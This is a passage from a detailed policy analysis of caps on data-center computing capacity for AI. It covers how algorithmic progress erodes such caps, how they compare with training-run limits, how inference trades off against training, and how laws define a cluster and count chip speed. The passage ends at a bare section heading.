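Lowering the cap tenfold offsets only about two years of algorithmic progress at the threefold rate, or 15 months at the sixfold rate. To keep a one-year breakout time for five years, a government would need a cap of about 330 H100-equivalents at the threefold rate, but only 10 at the sixfold rate. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress alone therefore changes the required cap more than thirtyfold.

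The plan in *A Narrow Path* is meant to work for at least 20 years. One reader of its online summary called algorithmic progress the plan's primary weakness, because regulating and monitoring large data centers does not easily stop such progress. The arithmetic supports this criticism of the speed limit, but the plan also has other restrictions, including a ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems.

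### Whether a cap slows algorithms too

A cap would stay effective for longer if it also held back research on algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the computing speed of the hardware used in the original experiments for 36 pre-training innovations, all used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two openly released models. About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from experiments on a single machine with eight older chips, whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's.

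On this evidence, caps of 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP/s would not affect most such research. The study may miss some of a cap's effect because it leaves out the failed experiments that preceded published successes and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But researchers under a cap would use less computing power or run their chips for longer, so the count probably exaggerates how much a cap would block. The hardware used for these innovations roughly doubled each year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, a tenth of what ControlAI's limit would allow.

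However, getting the full benefit of a new method may take far more computation than inventing it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023. The gains from both changes grow with the size of the training run, so much of what looks like steady improvement over time may come from developers training larger models each year. If so, progress would be slower than the historical rates suggest in a world that stopped scaling up, and the durations in the table above would shrink less quickly. The finding depends partly on extrapolating from small experiments to much larger models, so it casts doubt on the fast estimates but is not yet strong enough to justify planning on slow ones.

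### Lowering the cap or limiting research

The most direct way to counter erosion is to lower the cap on a schedule. To hold breakout time constant, the cap has to fall as fast as the computation needed for training. A cap that started at 10^20 FLOP/s would fall to about 400 H100-equivalents after five years if progress were threefold a year, and to about 13 if it were sixfold. The lower figure is below MIRI's limit for unmonitored clusters. Even at the slower rate, the owner of a site built to the original cap would have to switch off two-thirds of its chips in the first year. A schedule also fixes the rate in advance, though available estimates of yearly progress range from threefold to sixtyfold.

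*The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, an essay from 2023, shows how a moving limit could account for better algorithms. It proposes that the largest permitted training run grow by 58 percent a year from a base of 10^24 FLOP in 2022. The limit applies to computation adjusted for better methods. If an innovation cuts the computation needed by some factor, every run that uses it counts as that many times more computation. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the permitted number of actual operations would fall by almost half each year. Some readers worried about the world's growing stock of chips under such a limit. The further the legal limit falls behind available hardware, the further a violator could jump ahead by ignoring it. A falling capacity cap would have the same problem, especially if owners kept disconnected chips in storage.

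Another option is to let a technical body change the number as evidence comes in. The EU's AI Office can already move its training threshold up or down, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security had the same power under an export-control framework, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). In MIRI's draft agreement, the head of the technical body could immediately change the training thresholds or the size of an unmonitored cluster if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, each with a veto. The technical body would also evaluate models from monitored training runs, which would give it some warning that the same amount of computation could now produce a more capable model.

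Neither approach works once the cap has to be very small. Enforcement gets harder as the computation needed for a violation shrinks, and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden chips is the first part to fail. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that if progress continues unabated, a single consumer GPU might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. One reader of MIRI's explanation of its thresholds thought superintelligence might already be possible with 10^20 FLOP. One H100 at full speed could do that much computation in about 27 hours, so no capacity cap could prevent a run of that size.

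For this reason, MIRI would restrict research on algorithms as well as hardware. Scher and colleagues say they are not happy about this but consider it necessary, because AI could keep improving through better methods if only computation were limited. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third as large each year, until they were watching ordinary home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of average progress. A similar discovery could make a schedule of falling limits too loose before any official noticed, and a different approach to AI that needed far less computation would be an even bigger problem.

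The draft would therefore ban research that advances general AI capabilities or undermines verification. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, expects that any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions of this kind. They could fail, he says, if researchers moved to countries that refuse to cooperate or if governments kept inspectors out of classified programs. He adds that controls on human researchers would accomplish much less if AI systems learned to do the research themselves.

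### The dispute over 16 chips

In an online discussion of the draft, a commenter thought MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters was a bit too low. The largest training runs at the time took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which 16 H100s at 50 percent utilization would need 1,981 years to match. The commenter argued that governments should allow smaller runs, after adjusting for better algorithms, because runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe. Assuming a tenfold improvement in algorithms and a target of about 50 years to match such a run, the commenter proposed a threshold of about 64 H100s.

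MIRI answered that most of the disagreement came from which training total they used. The commenter had measured the cluster against today's largest runs, while the draft bans anything above 10^24 FLOP, which is 500 times smaller. MIRI also recommended assuming 8-bit precision, which doubles the speed of each chip. With that change, 64 H100s at 50 percent utilization would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months, while 16 would take two years. Others in the discussion said that 16 H100s do not have enough memory for a frontier training run, and that a tenfold improvement in algorithms was far too little to assume over 50 years.

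Threefold progress a year would use up the tenfold allowance in about two years, so the commenter's 50 years depend on a research ban working almost completely. If the ban fails, a limit of 16 chips is not much safer than one of 64, because progress would make up the fourfold difference in 15 months at the threefold rate and nine months at the sixfold rate.

Raising the threshold to 64 chips would not make enforcement much easier. Scher and colleagues expect that governments could find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters of 16 chips, but the draft still allows the threshold to be lowered further, perhaps to 8.

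The commenter and MIRI still disagree about whether today's largest models are a safe reference point. The commenter treats these models' record as evidence that anything less capable is acceptable. MIRI doesn't think current models are catastrophically dangerous, but it believes they may be close to some dangerous capabilities, such as automating AI research, so it wants the limit set some margin below them. That margin is temporary, because with threefold progress each year, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would match today's 5 × 10^26 FLOP models in under six years.

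## What a capacity limit catches and misses compared with a limit on training runs

A per-run cap prohibits an oversized training run, while a capacity cap only slows it down. But a capacity cap has at least some effect on most other work in a data center, which a per-run cap does not cover.

The table compares a per-run cap of 10^27 FLOP with a capacity cap of 10^20 FLOP/s per site. At 40 percent utilization, a site of that capacity does about 1.3 × 10^27 useful operations a year.

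| Use of the data center | Per-run cap | Capacity cap |
|---|---|---|
| One pre-training run above 10^27 FLOP | Prohibits it | Stretches it beyond 290 days |
| Many runs of 10^25 FLOP | No effect | Allows about 126 a year per site |
| Repeated further training of one model | Binds only if the law adds the rounds together | Limits the total work per year, however the developer divides it |
| Reinforcement learning | Binds only if the law counts it as training | Limits each site, but the developer can move part of the work |
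| Copies of a finished model doing AI research | No effect | Limits the number of copies per site |
| Commercial inference | No effect | Limits each site, but not the whole service |

### Pre-training and further training

Both limits target large individual training runs. The limit on training runs is stricter for these runs, because a capacity limit alone would let a developer willing to wait long enough lawfully train a model of any size.

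A per-run cap doesn't restrict medium-sized runs. Colossus 2 could complete about 1,900 runs of 10^25 FLOP in a year, and none would come near the limit of 10^27 FLOP. Developers use smaller runs to test methods and data before a large one. The accounting rules in *Keep the Future Human* don't count discarded trials toward the final model's total, so a developer could use far more than 10^27 FLOP searching for the best methods and data. A capacity cap would slow this search at any one site, but the developer could do the remaining runs at other sites because separate runs don't need to exchange data.

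Building on an earlier model creates harder cases. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes a developer who trains a model to just under a threshold and then improves it in another run that also stays under. EU law probably adds together the computation used in both runs, while Biden's order left this unclear. Counting every small round of further training would be impractical, because the model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

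Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore ignore further training until it exceeds 15 percent of the original computation. They derive the figure from the Chinchilla scaling law, in which a model's error is inversely proportional to training computation raised to the power 0.15. Error varies by about 1 percent by chance, so they look for a 2 percent reduction in error. That requires 14.4 percent more computation (0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144), which they round up to 15 percent.

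A developer can also save computation through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves up to tenfold, and they suggest thresholds ten times lower for distilled models. The tenfold figure is optimistic because it is based partly on how much smaller distilled models are than the models they are trained from. In one comparison they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less computation, a 2.5-fold saving. Enlarging a trained model and training the added parts saves 20 to 76 percent of the computation.

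Under a capacity cap, splitting a 10^27 FLOP training program into ten rounds saves no time, and nobody has to decide which rounds belong to the same model. Erben and colleagues warn that frequent updates are making that decision harder. Distillation still weakens a capacity cap because it reduces the computation needed. If distilling from a suitable teacher model cut the computation tenfold, a site running at 10^20 FLOP/s could match a model trained with 10^27 FLOP in about a month.

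### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a person or program grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, although its purpose is training.

*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommended measuring only pre-training, because later training usually added about 1 percent more computation. A year later, xAI (now SpaceXAI) reportedly used about as much computation on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for its model Grok 4, according to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). Counting only pre-training would miss about half of that total. The EU study by Erben and colleagues, which Heim co-wrote, recommends counting by default all computation that contributes directly to changes in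 a model's weights.

A regulator enforcing a capacity cap would not need to distinguish training from inference. But the cap constrains reinforcement learning less than it constrains pre-training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning requires devices to exchange fewer weight updates, which suits it to scattered hardware. A developer could have a model attempt tasks at several sites, send the resulting text and grades to one of them for training, and periodically send the new weights back to the others.

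Ord describes a way to repeat this cycle many times. A model uses extra computation to produce better answers, and the developer trains a new model to give those answers without the extra computation. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. It called its model thousands of times to search for each move, then trained the model to predict what the search would choose. Within 72 hours it was winning 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Ord is not certain the method would work for language models, because each round might help less than the last or take too long. If it did work, a law that treated every round as a separate training run could miss most of the improvement.

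*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) finds that conditions for the cycle are improving. Developers are training smaller models on more data than is optimal under scaling laws, which makes inference cheaper. The cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of tests has fallen by a median of 73-fold a year, or 27-fold by another way of averaging. Neither trend shows whether developers are running such cycles.

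### Copies of a finished model

A per-run cap has no further effect once training ends. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares the EU threshold, Biden's revoked order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and finds that none of the thresholds places duties on inference. Under such a cap, a company could use all its chips to run copies of a lawful model that do AI research.

A capacity cap limits the number of copies of a trained model that can run at once, almost in proportion to the computing capacity it allows. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* explains that doubling the computation for inference lets a company run twice as many copies and get twice the output.

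The number of copies depends on how much computation it takes to generate a token (a word or part of a word). A model with N weights needs about 2N floating-point operations (FLOP) per token, while training it on D tokens takes about 6ND. Developers who follow the standard scaling laws increase D in proportion to N, so training computation grows with the square of N, and computation per token grows with the square root of training computation. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP needs about 10^11 FLOP per token, which implies about 3 × 10^12 for a model trained with 10^27.

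If each copy of the larger model writes 100 tokens a second, Colossus 2 could run about 1.9 million copies, a site at 10^20 FLOP/s about 130,000, and a site at 10^19 FLOP/s about 13,000. These figures assume 40 percent utilization, which is optimistic for inference, but they roughly match an estimate that Ord cites from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei expected that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Even under ControlAI's hard limit, one site could run a very large number of copies as AI researchers.

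A capacity limit would also apply to data centers that run commercial inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a ratio of about 1 to 4 between training and inference computation, and predicts that inference's share will grow. A cap applied across the industry would therefore mostly affect services to users. But users' requests are independent, so a company can spread a service over many buildings that are each under the cap.

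A fixed capacity also yields more work each year. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, capacity for running AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. That implies about 1.8 times as much agent work from the same computing capacity. If this continued, a site held at its cap would nearly double its agent work every year.

### Trading training for inference

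Inference also matters because extra computation on each answer can partly replace training. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. A developer can also have a model produce many answers and keep the best one, which works well if a program can check them with little computation.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated exchange rates from five such techniques. The table lists their rates and two later estimates. Each row shows how much more inference per answer would make up for a given reduction in training.

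| Estimate | Increase in inference | Reduction in training |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, tasks that divide into steps | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, coding and formal proofs with cheap checking | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| Ord | 10 times | 3 to 10 times |
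| Ruiloba Portilla | about 25 times | 10 times |

Ruiloba Portilla's rate comes from GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70 percent, while models trained with ten times as much computation needed 111,300. That is a ratio of 14, not the published 25. Counting tokens may further overstate the extra computation needed, because smaller models use fewer operations per token. By the square-root rule, a model trained with a tenth of the computation would use about a third as many operations per token, so its inference would take only four or five times as much computation. Someone avoiding a training limit may therefore need less extra computation for inference than the published rate suggests.

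Ord and Ruiloba Portilla disagree about how far extra inference can substitute for training. Ord suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^27 FLOP by using 10,000 times more inference, although he expects gains to level off with current techniques. Ruiloba Portilla thinks a substitution that large is unlikely. In his data, gains shrank as models used more tokens, and models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens. He also compared two models that OpenAI released together, one trained with nine times the computation of the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each added token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on another test.

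This is good evidence that training still matters, but it isn't conclusive for problems with checkable answers. Ruiloba Portilla's data leave out the method of generating many answers and selecting among them, for which Villalobos and Atkinson found the largest savings. He also finds that newer models can generally benefit from more tokens before their scores level off.

Legislators could try to revise training thresholds to account for inference. Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training and adding it to the model's total. In an earlier version of *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord warned that including inference in the threshold "would face serious problems". In the later version, he suggests a lower threshold for models trained to use large amounts of inference, or tests of what models can do when allowed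 a large amount of it. He adds that the code of practice under the EU's AI Act already requires developers to account for inference when they assess a model.

A capacity cap limits operations for both training and inference, so it needs no exchange rate between them. However, it matters mainly for heavy inference on a large scale. At 10^11 FLOP per token, the 1.6 million tokens in Ruiloba Portilla's example would take 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP, which one H100 could do in about seven minutes at 40 percent utilization. Someone who wants better answers to a few questions, such as how to obtain a biological weapon, doesn't need a large data center.

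A company that wanted to improve every customer's answers by using more inference would need a large data center. If each answer takes 100 times as much inference, a site can serve only a hundredth as many requests, so the operator of a capped site has to choose between giving better answers and giving more of them. Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to sell the cheaper versions and keep the expensive ones for small-scale uses, which might include speeding up their own AI research.

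### The case for limiting capacity

A capacity cap can be enforced before anyone begins a prohibited run. Suppose a developer starts a run of 10^28 FLOP on Colossus 2, which would take about 200 days. The running total would stay below a per-run cap of 10^27 FLOP for the first 20 days, so an inspector who arrived on day 15 would see computation still within the cap. A law could make developers declare the total in advance, but a developer willing to break the law could declare a smaller number. Under a capacity cap, the owner breaks the law as soon as they install too many chips at the site.

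Inspectors also need less information to enforce a capacity cap than a per-run cap. For a capacity cap, they need to know how many chips a site has and how fast each one is. For a per-run cap, they must work out which operations belong to the same model, possibly over months and in several buildings. Heim and Koessler think cloud companies could verify training totals without seeing a developer's data or the design of its model, but that still depends on honest records from the company that runs the machines.

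Direct controls on inference depend even more on cooperation. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. Counting chips does not depend on software that the operator controls, although a state could still hide an entire site.

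The remaining argument for the cap is that it covers computing used to run models as well as to train them. Heim and Koessler observe that Biden's order had a separate reporting rule for large clusters, which applied to possession of the hardware and so covered both uses. A government worried about large numbers of AI workers, as well as about the next large model, has reason to want that wider coverage.

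### Capacity as a measure of risk

That breadth makes capacity a poor guide to how dangerous any particular model is. Heim and Koessler consider training computation the best available measure for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because it is easy to calculate, hard to reduce without losing capability, and available before a model exists. Training with more computation also costs more, so a high threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler still call computation a crude proxy, because it correlates imperfectly with a model's errors, errors correlate imperfectly with capabilities, and capabilities correlate imperfectly with risk.

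For this reason they would use a training threshold only as an initial filter. A developer who crossed it would notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine most of the safety measures. They argue that a cruder measure should have less burdensome and less final consequences. A permanent ban on either large runs or large sites goes well beyond that. A capacity cap is harder to defend on these grounds than a limit on training runs, because it also relies on the weak link between what a site could train and what its owner actually trains. The cap would apply equally to a site that spends a year training a single frontier model and an identical site that answers customers' questions with an old one.

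Supporters of a cap can reply that it is meant to limit the worst a site could do, not to rank models, so the site's potential is the right thing to measure. The drawback is that harmless work has to fit under the same limit. Whether that is acceptable depends on how likely one thinks the worst case is and on whether inspectors could reliably identify harmless sites.

Bounding the worst case is also hard because running a dangerous model takes much less capacity than training one. A developer could train such a model slowly at a capped site, train it in a country without a cap, or obtain weights trained before the law took effect. A site with a capacity of 10^19 FLOP/s could then run about 13,000 copies of a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, although training that model there would have taken 8 years. A limit on training runs doesn't prevent this either, unless the law also forbids running models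 trained in violation of the limit.

### Many sites under one owner

A limit on the capacity of each site does not restrict the number of sites. The next table compares Colossus 2 with fifteen sites that have one owner and the same total capacity, again at 40 percent utilization and with no training run spread over more than one site.

| | Colossus 2 | Fifteen sites at 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
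| Total capacity | 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
| Time to finish one run of 10^27 FLOP | 20 days | 290 days |
| Runs of 10^27 FLOP finished in 290 days | about 15 | 15 |
| Runs of 10^25 FLOP in a year | about 1,900 | about 1,900 |
| Copies of a model trained with 10^27 FLOP | about 1.9 million | about 1.9 million |

A limit per site changes only how long a single run takes. It restrains work whose chips must exchange data constantly, mainly large pre-training runs. It does not reduce a company's capacity for work that can be split into independent tasks, if the company can afford more buildings.

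This is a serious weakness if the main worry is automated AI research. Copies of a model can work in different buildings and send one another text, code and results. Barnett's study of past innovations suggests that many of the copies' experiments would fit under any of the proposed caps. The cap would have more effect when the company tried to use the results to train a much larger model, delaying that step while the research continued.

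Splitting up a fleet may also suit some owners because, as Ord notes, dispersed inference avoids the difficulty of securing a huge amount of electricity in one place. He adds that governments would learn less from watching the largest data centers if important work moved to smaller ones. A capacity cap would encourage that move and leave inspectors with more sites to visit.

A government could instead limit the total capacity of each owner. Such a rule would restrict cloud companies most, since they rent chips to many unrelated customers, and an AI developer could get around it by renting from several of them. A country that limited both individual data centers and training runs would still have no limit on its total computing capacity, because neither rule restricts how many data centers an owner can have.

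### Using the two limits together

*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both pair a limit on the total computation used to train a model with a limit on computing speed. The training limit applies wherever a developer trains the model, so it covers a long, slow run at a small site and a run divided among several sites. If a developer secretly ignores the training limit, a capacity limit makes it take longer to train a prohibited model.

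MIRI's draft agreement relies on monitoring facilities instead of limiting their size. This allows far more harmless inference than a capacity cap would, but inspectors must be able to recognize a prohibited training run among the chips' other work.

*Keep the Future Human* pairs a limit on total training computation with a limit on the rate of computation, which closes some of the gaps in a simple per-run cap. The training total includes computation used for earlier models, so a developer can't avoid the limit through further training or distillation. A model that exceeds either limit falls into the highest of five risk tiers, where both training and deployment are prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap. A company therefore couldn't lawfully run an oversized model that someone else had trained.

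Below the limits, Aguirre's requirements depend on what a model can do. Developers of a system that is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence would need a national authority to approve their safety plan before training. If the system were strong in only two of these, they would only have to register before training, but before deployment they would need approval of a safety case, which is a documented argument that the risk is acceptable. This is close to Heim and Koessler's view that evaluations should determine most safety measures, except that Aguirre adds a hard ban above the limits.

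Aguirre's rate limit could also cover a fleet, because it applies to connected computation wherever the chips are. If copies of an AI researcher in fifteen buildings used one another's results, their combined speed could exceed 10^20 FLOP/s. But Aguirre doesn't count computation as connected once people have significantly changed the results, so a company could divide the copies into teams and have employees rewrite whatever passed between them. Inspectors would then have to judge how much the employees had changed, which is far harder than counting chips.

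## Defining and measuring a single data center

Counting chips is simpler than tracing what they compute, but a law must first define which chips belong to the same data center and how many operations per second each chip adds to the total. American officials drafted both definitions for reporting rules, and MIRI drafted both for its international agreement. None of these drafts was written for a capacity cap, under which small differences in wording could determine whether a building is lawful.

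### Four definitions of a cluster

President Biden's Executive Order 14,110 had the best-known definition, which required a cluster to meet three conditions (Federal Register, 2023). Its machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter", be "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s" (billion bits per second), and together have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. "Transitively" means that a chain of fast links is enough. If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even without a direct link.

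Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order also used the definition in a planned rule that would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models on such a cluster. The figures were provisional, because the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions and update them regularly.

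The Commerce Department proposed its own version in the Federal Register (2024). It dropped the requirement that the machines share a data center and raised the link-speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s. It also specified some of the arithmetic that the order had left open, as described below. Owners would have had to notify the department every quarter, including about clusters they planned to acquire within six months, and answer its questions within 30 days. The department thought no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters.

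California's SB 1047 kept the order's 100 Gbit/s threshold but, like the Commerce proposal, did not require a cluster to be in a single data center. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which reproduces the bill, cluster operators would have had to identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a model the bill covered, ask what the computing was for, keep records for seven years and be able to shut the customer's models down. Fines for operators would have started at up to $50,000 and been capped at $10 million for related violations.

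All three texts attached duties to large clusters without limiting their size, and none is in force. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, and President Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025. A 2026 order sets up voluntary oversight of frontier models but does not require licenses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

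MIRI's unit is the "covered chip cluster", which Scher and colleagues define as any set of AI chips or networked cluster with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips form a networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 Gbit/s in total, or if they work together on a task.

| Definition | Same data center | Link speed | Capacity | Consequence |
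|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14,110 | Required | Over 100 Gbit/s | 10^20 operations per second | Report the cluster |
| Commerce proposal | Not required | Over 300 Gbit/s | More than 10^20, without sparsity | Notify every quarter |
| SB 1047 | Not required | Over 100 Gbit/s | At least 10^20 | Identify large customers |
| MIRI's draft | Sufficient without a link | Over 25 Gbit/s in total, sufficient at any distance | More than 16 H100-equivalents in speed or memory | Move into a monitored facility |

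A vague boundary does little harm in a reporting rule, because an owner who is unsure whether the rule applies can simply file a report, but under a cap that owner might have to remove thousands of chips.

### Two halls under one cap

Suppose the law caps a single data center at 10^20 FLOP/s, about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and two neighboring halls each hold 60,000 H100-equivalents. Each hall has a capacity of 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, well below the cap, but together they have 1.2 × 10^20, 20 percent above it. The table shows how many data centers the halls count as under four possible boundaries.

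| Boundary | One owner, fast link | One owner, no link | Two owners, fast link | Two owners, no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Two | Two | Two | Two |
| Campus | One | One | One | One |
| Network link | One | Two | One | Two |
| Common ownership | One | One | Two | Two |

A building is easy to identify but nearly useless as the boundary of a data center. If the limit applied to each building, an owner with two halls of 60,000 H100-equivalents each could connect them with fiber and lawfully train on all 120,000. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^27 FLOP would then take about 240 days, compared with 480 in one hall. The owner could also add more halls, and with ten the run would take 48 days.

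A campus boundary treats everything on adjoining land, or within a set distance, as one site. Epoch AI's working rule, for example, uses about 10 kilometers but also requires a common owner or operator. If the law ignored ownership, neighboring companies would have to share one allowance. Under a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents, a company with 60,000 would leave only 40,000 for the company next door, even if the two were unrelated rivals. A developer could also get around any fixed distance by building a second hall just beyond it.

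Defining a data center by its network connections best fits the purpose of a cap, which is to limit how many chips can work on one task. The weakness is that owners can easily change those connections. If the fiber is already in the ground, an owner could link two compliant data centers overnight into one that exceeds the cap, then disconnect them before an inspection. The definition also has no geographic limit, so two linked campuses in different states would count as one data center. That could be an advantage if developers learn to train across long distances.

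Defining a data center by common ownership prevents one company from splitting a site on paper, but only if the law treats what subsidiaries own as belonging to their parent company. SB 1047 would have required courts to take a similar approach to liability, disregarding corporate formalities and holding affiliated companies liable together if they had arranged their structure to avoid liability and the arrangement would frustrate recovery. But two unrelated landlords could each own one hall and rent it to the same AI developer. A rule based on who uses the chips would cover that case, but the data center's boundary would then move whenever a lease changed. Unless the law also set a maximum distance between buildings, a common-ownership rule would turn a limit on single data centers into a limit on whole companies.

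Biden's order would have counted the halls as one cluster only if a fast link connected them and two buildings could be a "single datacenter", a phrase the cluster definition doesn't explain. The Commerce proposal and SB 1047 would have required only a fast enough link. MIRI's draft lists three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building as an example of a covered cluster, but doesn't specify whether neighboring buildings are in the same place. This hardly matters under MIRI's draft, since each hall is thousands of times over its threshold.

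A cap would be harder to evade with the "or" in MIRI's definition than with the "and" in Biden's order. An owner could escape the order's definition by failing any one condition, for example by cutting the fast link between halls. If the law instead counted halls as one data center when they shared a campus or had a fast link, the owner would have to move them to separate campuses and cut the link. This rule would sometimes group unrelated neighbors together, so a workable law would probably let them apply to be counted separately.

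### What a link speed measures

The American texts don't specify whether the threshold applies to each cable or to the total between two groups of machines. If ten cables of 40 Gbit/s join the halls, their total of 400 Gbit/s exceeds every American threshold, but each cable alone falls below all of them. If the threshold applies to each cable, an owner could even install any number of 100 Gbit/s cables, a standard speed for network equipment, without exceeding the limit in the phrase "over 100 Gbit/s".

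MIRI avoids this by adding up the bandwidth between separate servers. Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so ordinary people would be unlikely to exceed it by accident. The low threshold also makes it harder to train a model across several small groups of chips.

A cap on large sites could use a higher link-speed threshold, but raising it narrows the rule. Machines joined by 200 Gbit/s links would have counted as connected under Biden's order but not under the Commerce proposal.

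### Why one chip has several speeds

Once the boundary is settled, an inspector can list the chips inside it and assign each one a speed. A chip's speed depends on the length of the numbers it handles. Shorter numbers need smaller multiplication circuits and take less time to move in and out of memory, so a chip that performs 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits might perform 2 × 10^15 at 8 bits and 4 × 10^15 at 4 bits, if it supports 4-bit numbers. Shorter numbers are also less exact, so a developer has to judge how much rounding error a model can tolerate.

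A cap of 10^20 operations per second would allow 100,000 of these chips if the law counted 16-bit operations, 50,000 if it counted 8-bit and 25,000 if it counted 4-bit. Biden's order, the Commerce proposal and SB 1047 all used the 10^20 figure without stating a precision.

Total processing performance (TPP), a measure from American export controls, corrects for this by multiplying speed by the length of the numbers. Scher and colleagues give the formula as

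TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula has a 2 because each step contains two operations.

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations, with each multiply-accumulate step counted as two operations. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. At 8 bits its speed doubles to 1,978 trillion and the bit length halves, which gives the same TPP. A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits would convert to 1.6 billion TPP, or about 101,000 H100s, and switching to 8-bit numbers would not change that count.

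In MIRI's draft, 15,824 is also the combined speed of 16 H100s, in trillions of operations per second. This equals the TPP of a single H100 because TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations, which is also 16 here. The combined TPP of the 16 chips is 253,184. Another version of the draft, on the website If Anyone Builds It, rounds the H100's speed up to 990 trillion and its TPP to 15,840. A legal limit would need to use one figure, even though the two versions differ by only 0.1 percent.

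### Sparsity and double counting

Manufacturers can also raise a chip's advertised speed by quoting its speed with sparsity. If enough of a model's weights are zero, in a pattern the chip supports, the chip can skip multiplying by them. This doubles the rated speed of recent Nvidia chips, although they do no more arithmetic than before. The TPP formula uses only the speed without sparsity, as did the Commerce proposal. The proposal also counted one multiply-accumulate step as two operations, in line with industry practice. Biden's order and SB 1047 didn't address either point.

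The table shows how many H100s would reach 10^20 operations per second under different counting rules.

| Counting rule | Speed of one H100 (trillion operations per second) | H100s at 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, multiply-accumulate counted once | 494.5 | 202,000 |
| 16-bit, multiply-accumulate counted twice | 989 | 101,000 |
| 16-bit with sparsity | 1,978 | 50,600 |
| 8-bit without sparsity | 1,978 | 50,600 |
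| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,956 | 25,300 |

The highest count is eight times the lowest, although the chips are identical in every row. The choice of counting method can also make it irrelevant where the data center's boundary is drawn. Each of the two halls exceeds the cap by itself if the law counts 8-bit operations, but the two together are under it if the law counts each multiply-accumulate step once at 16 bits.

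### El Capitan

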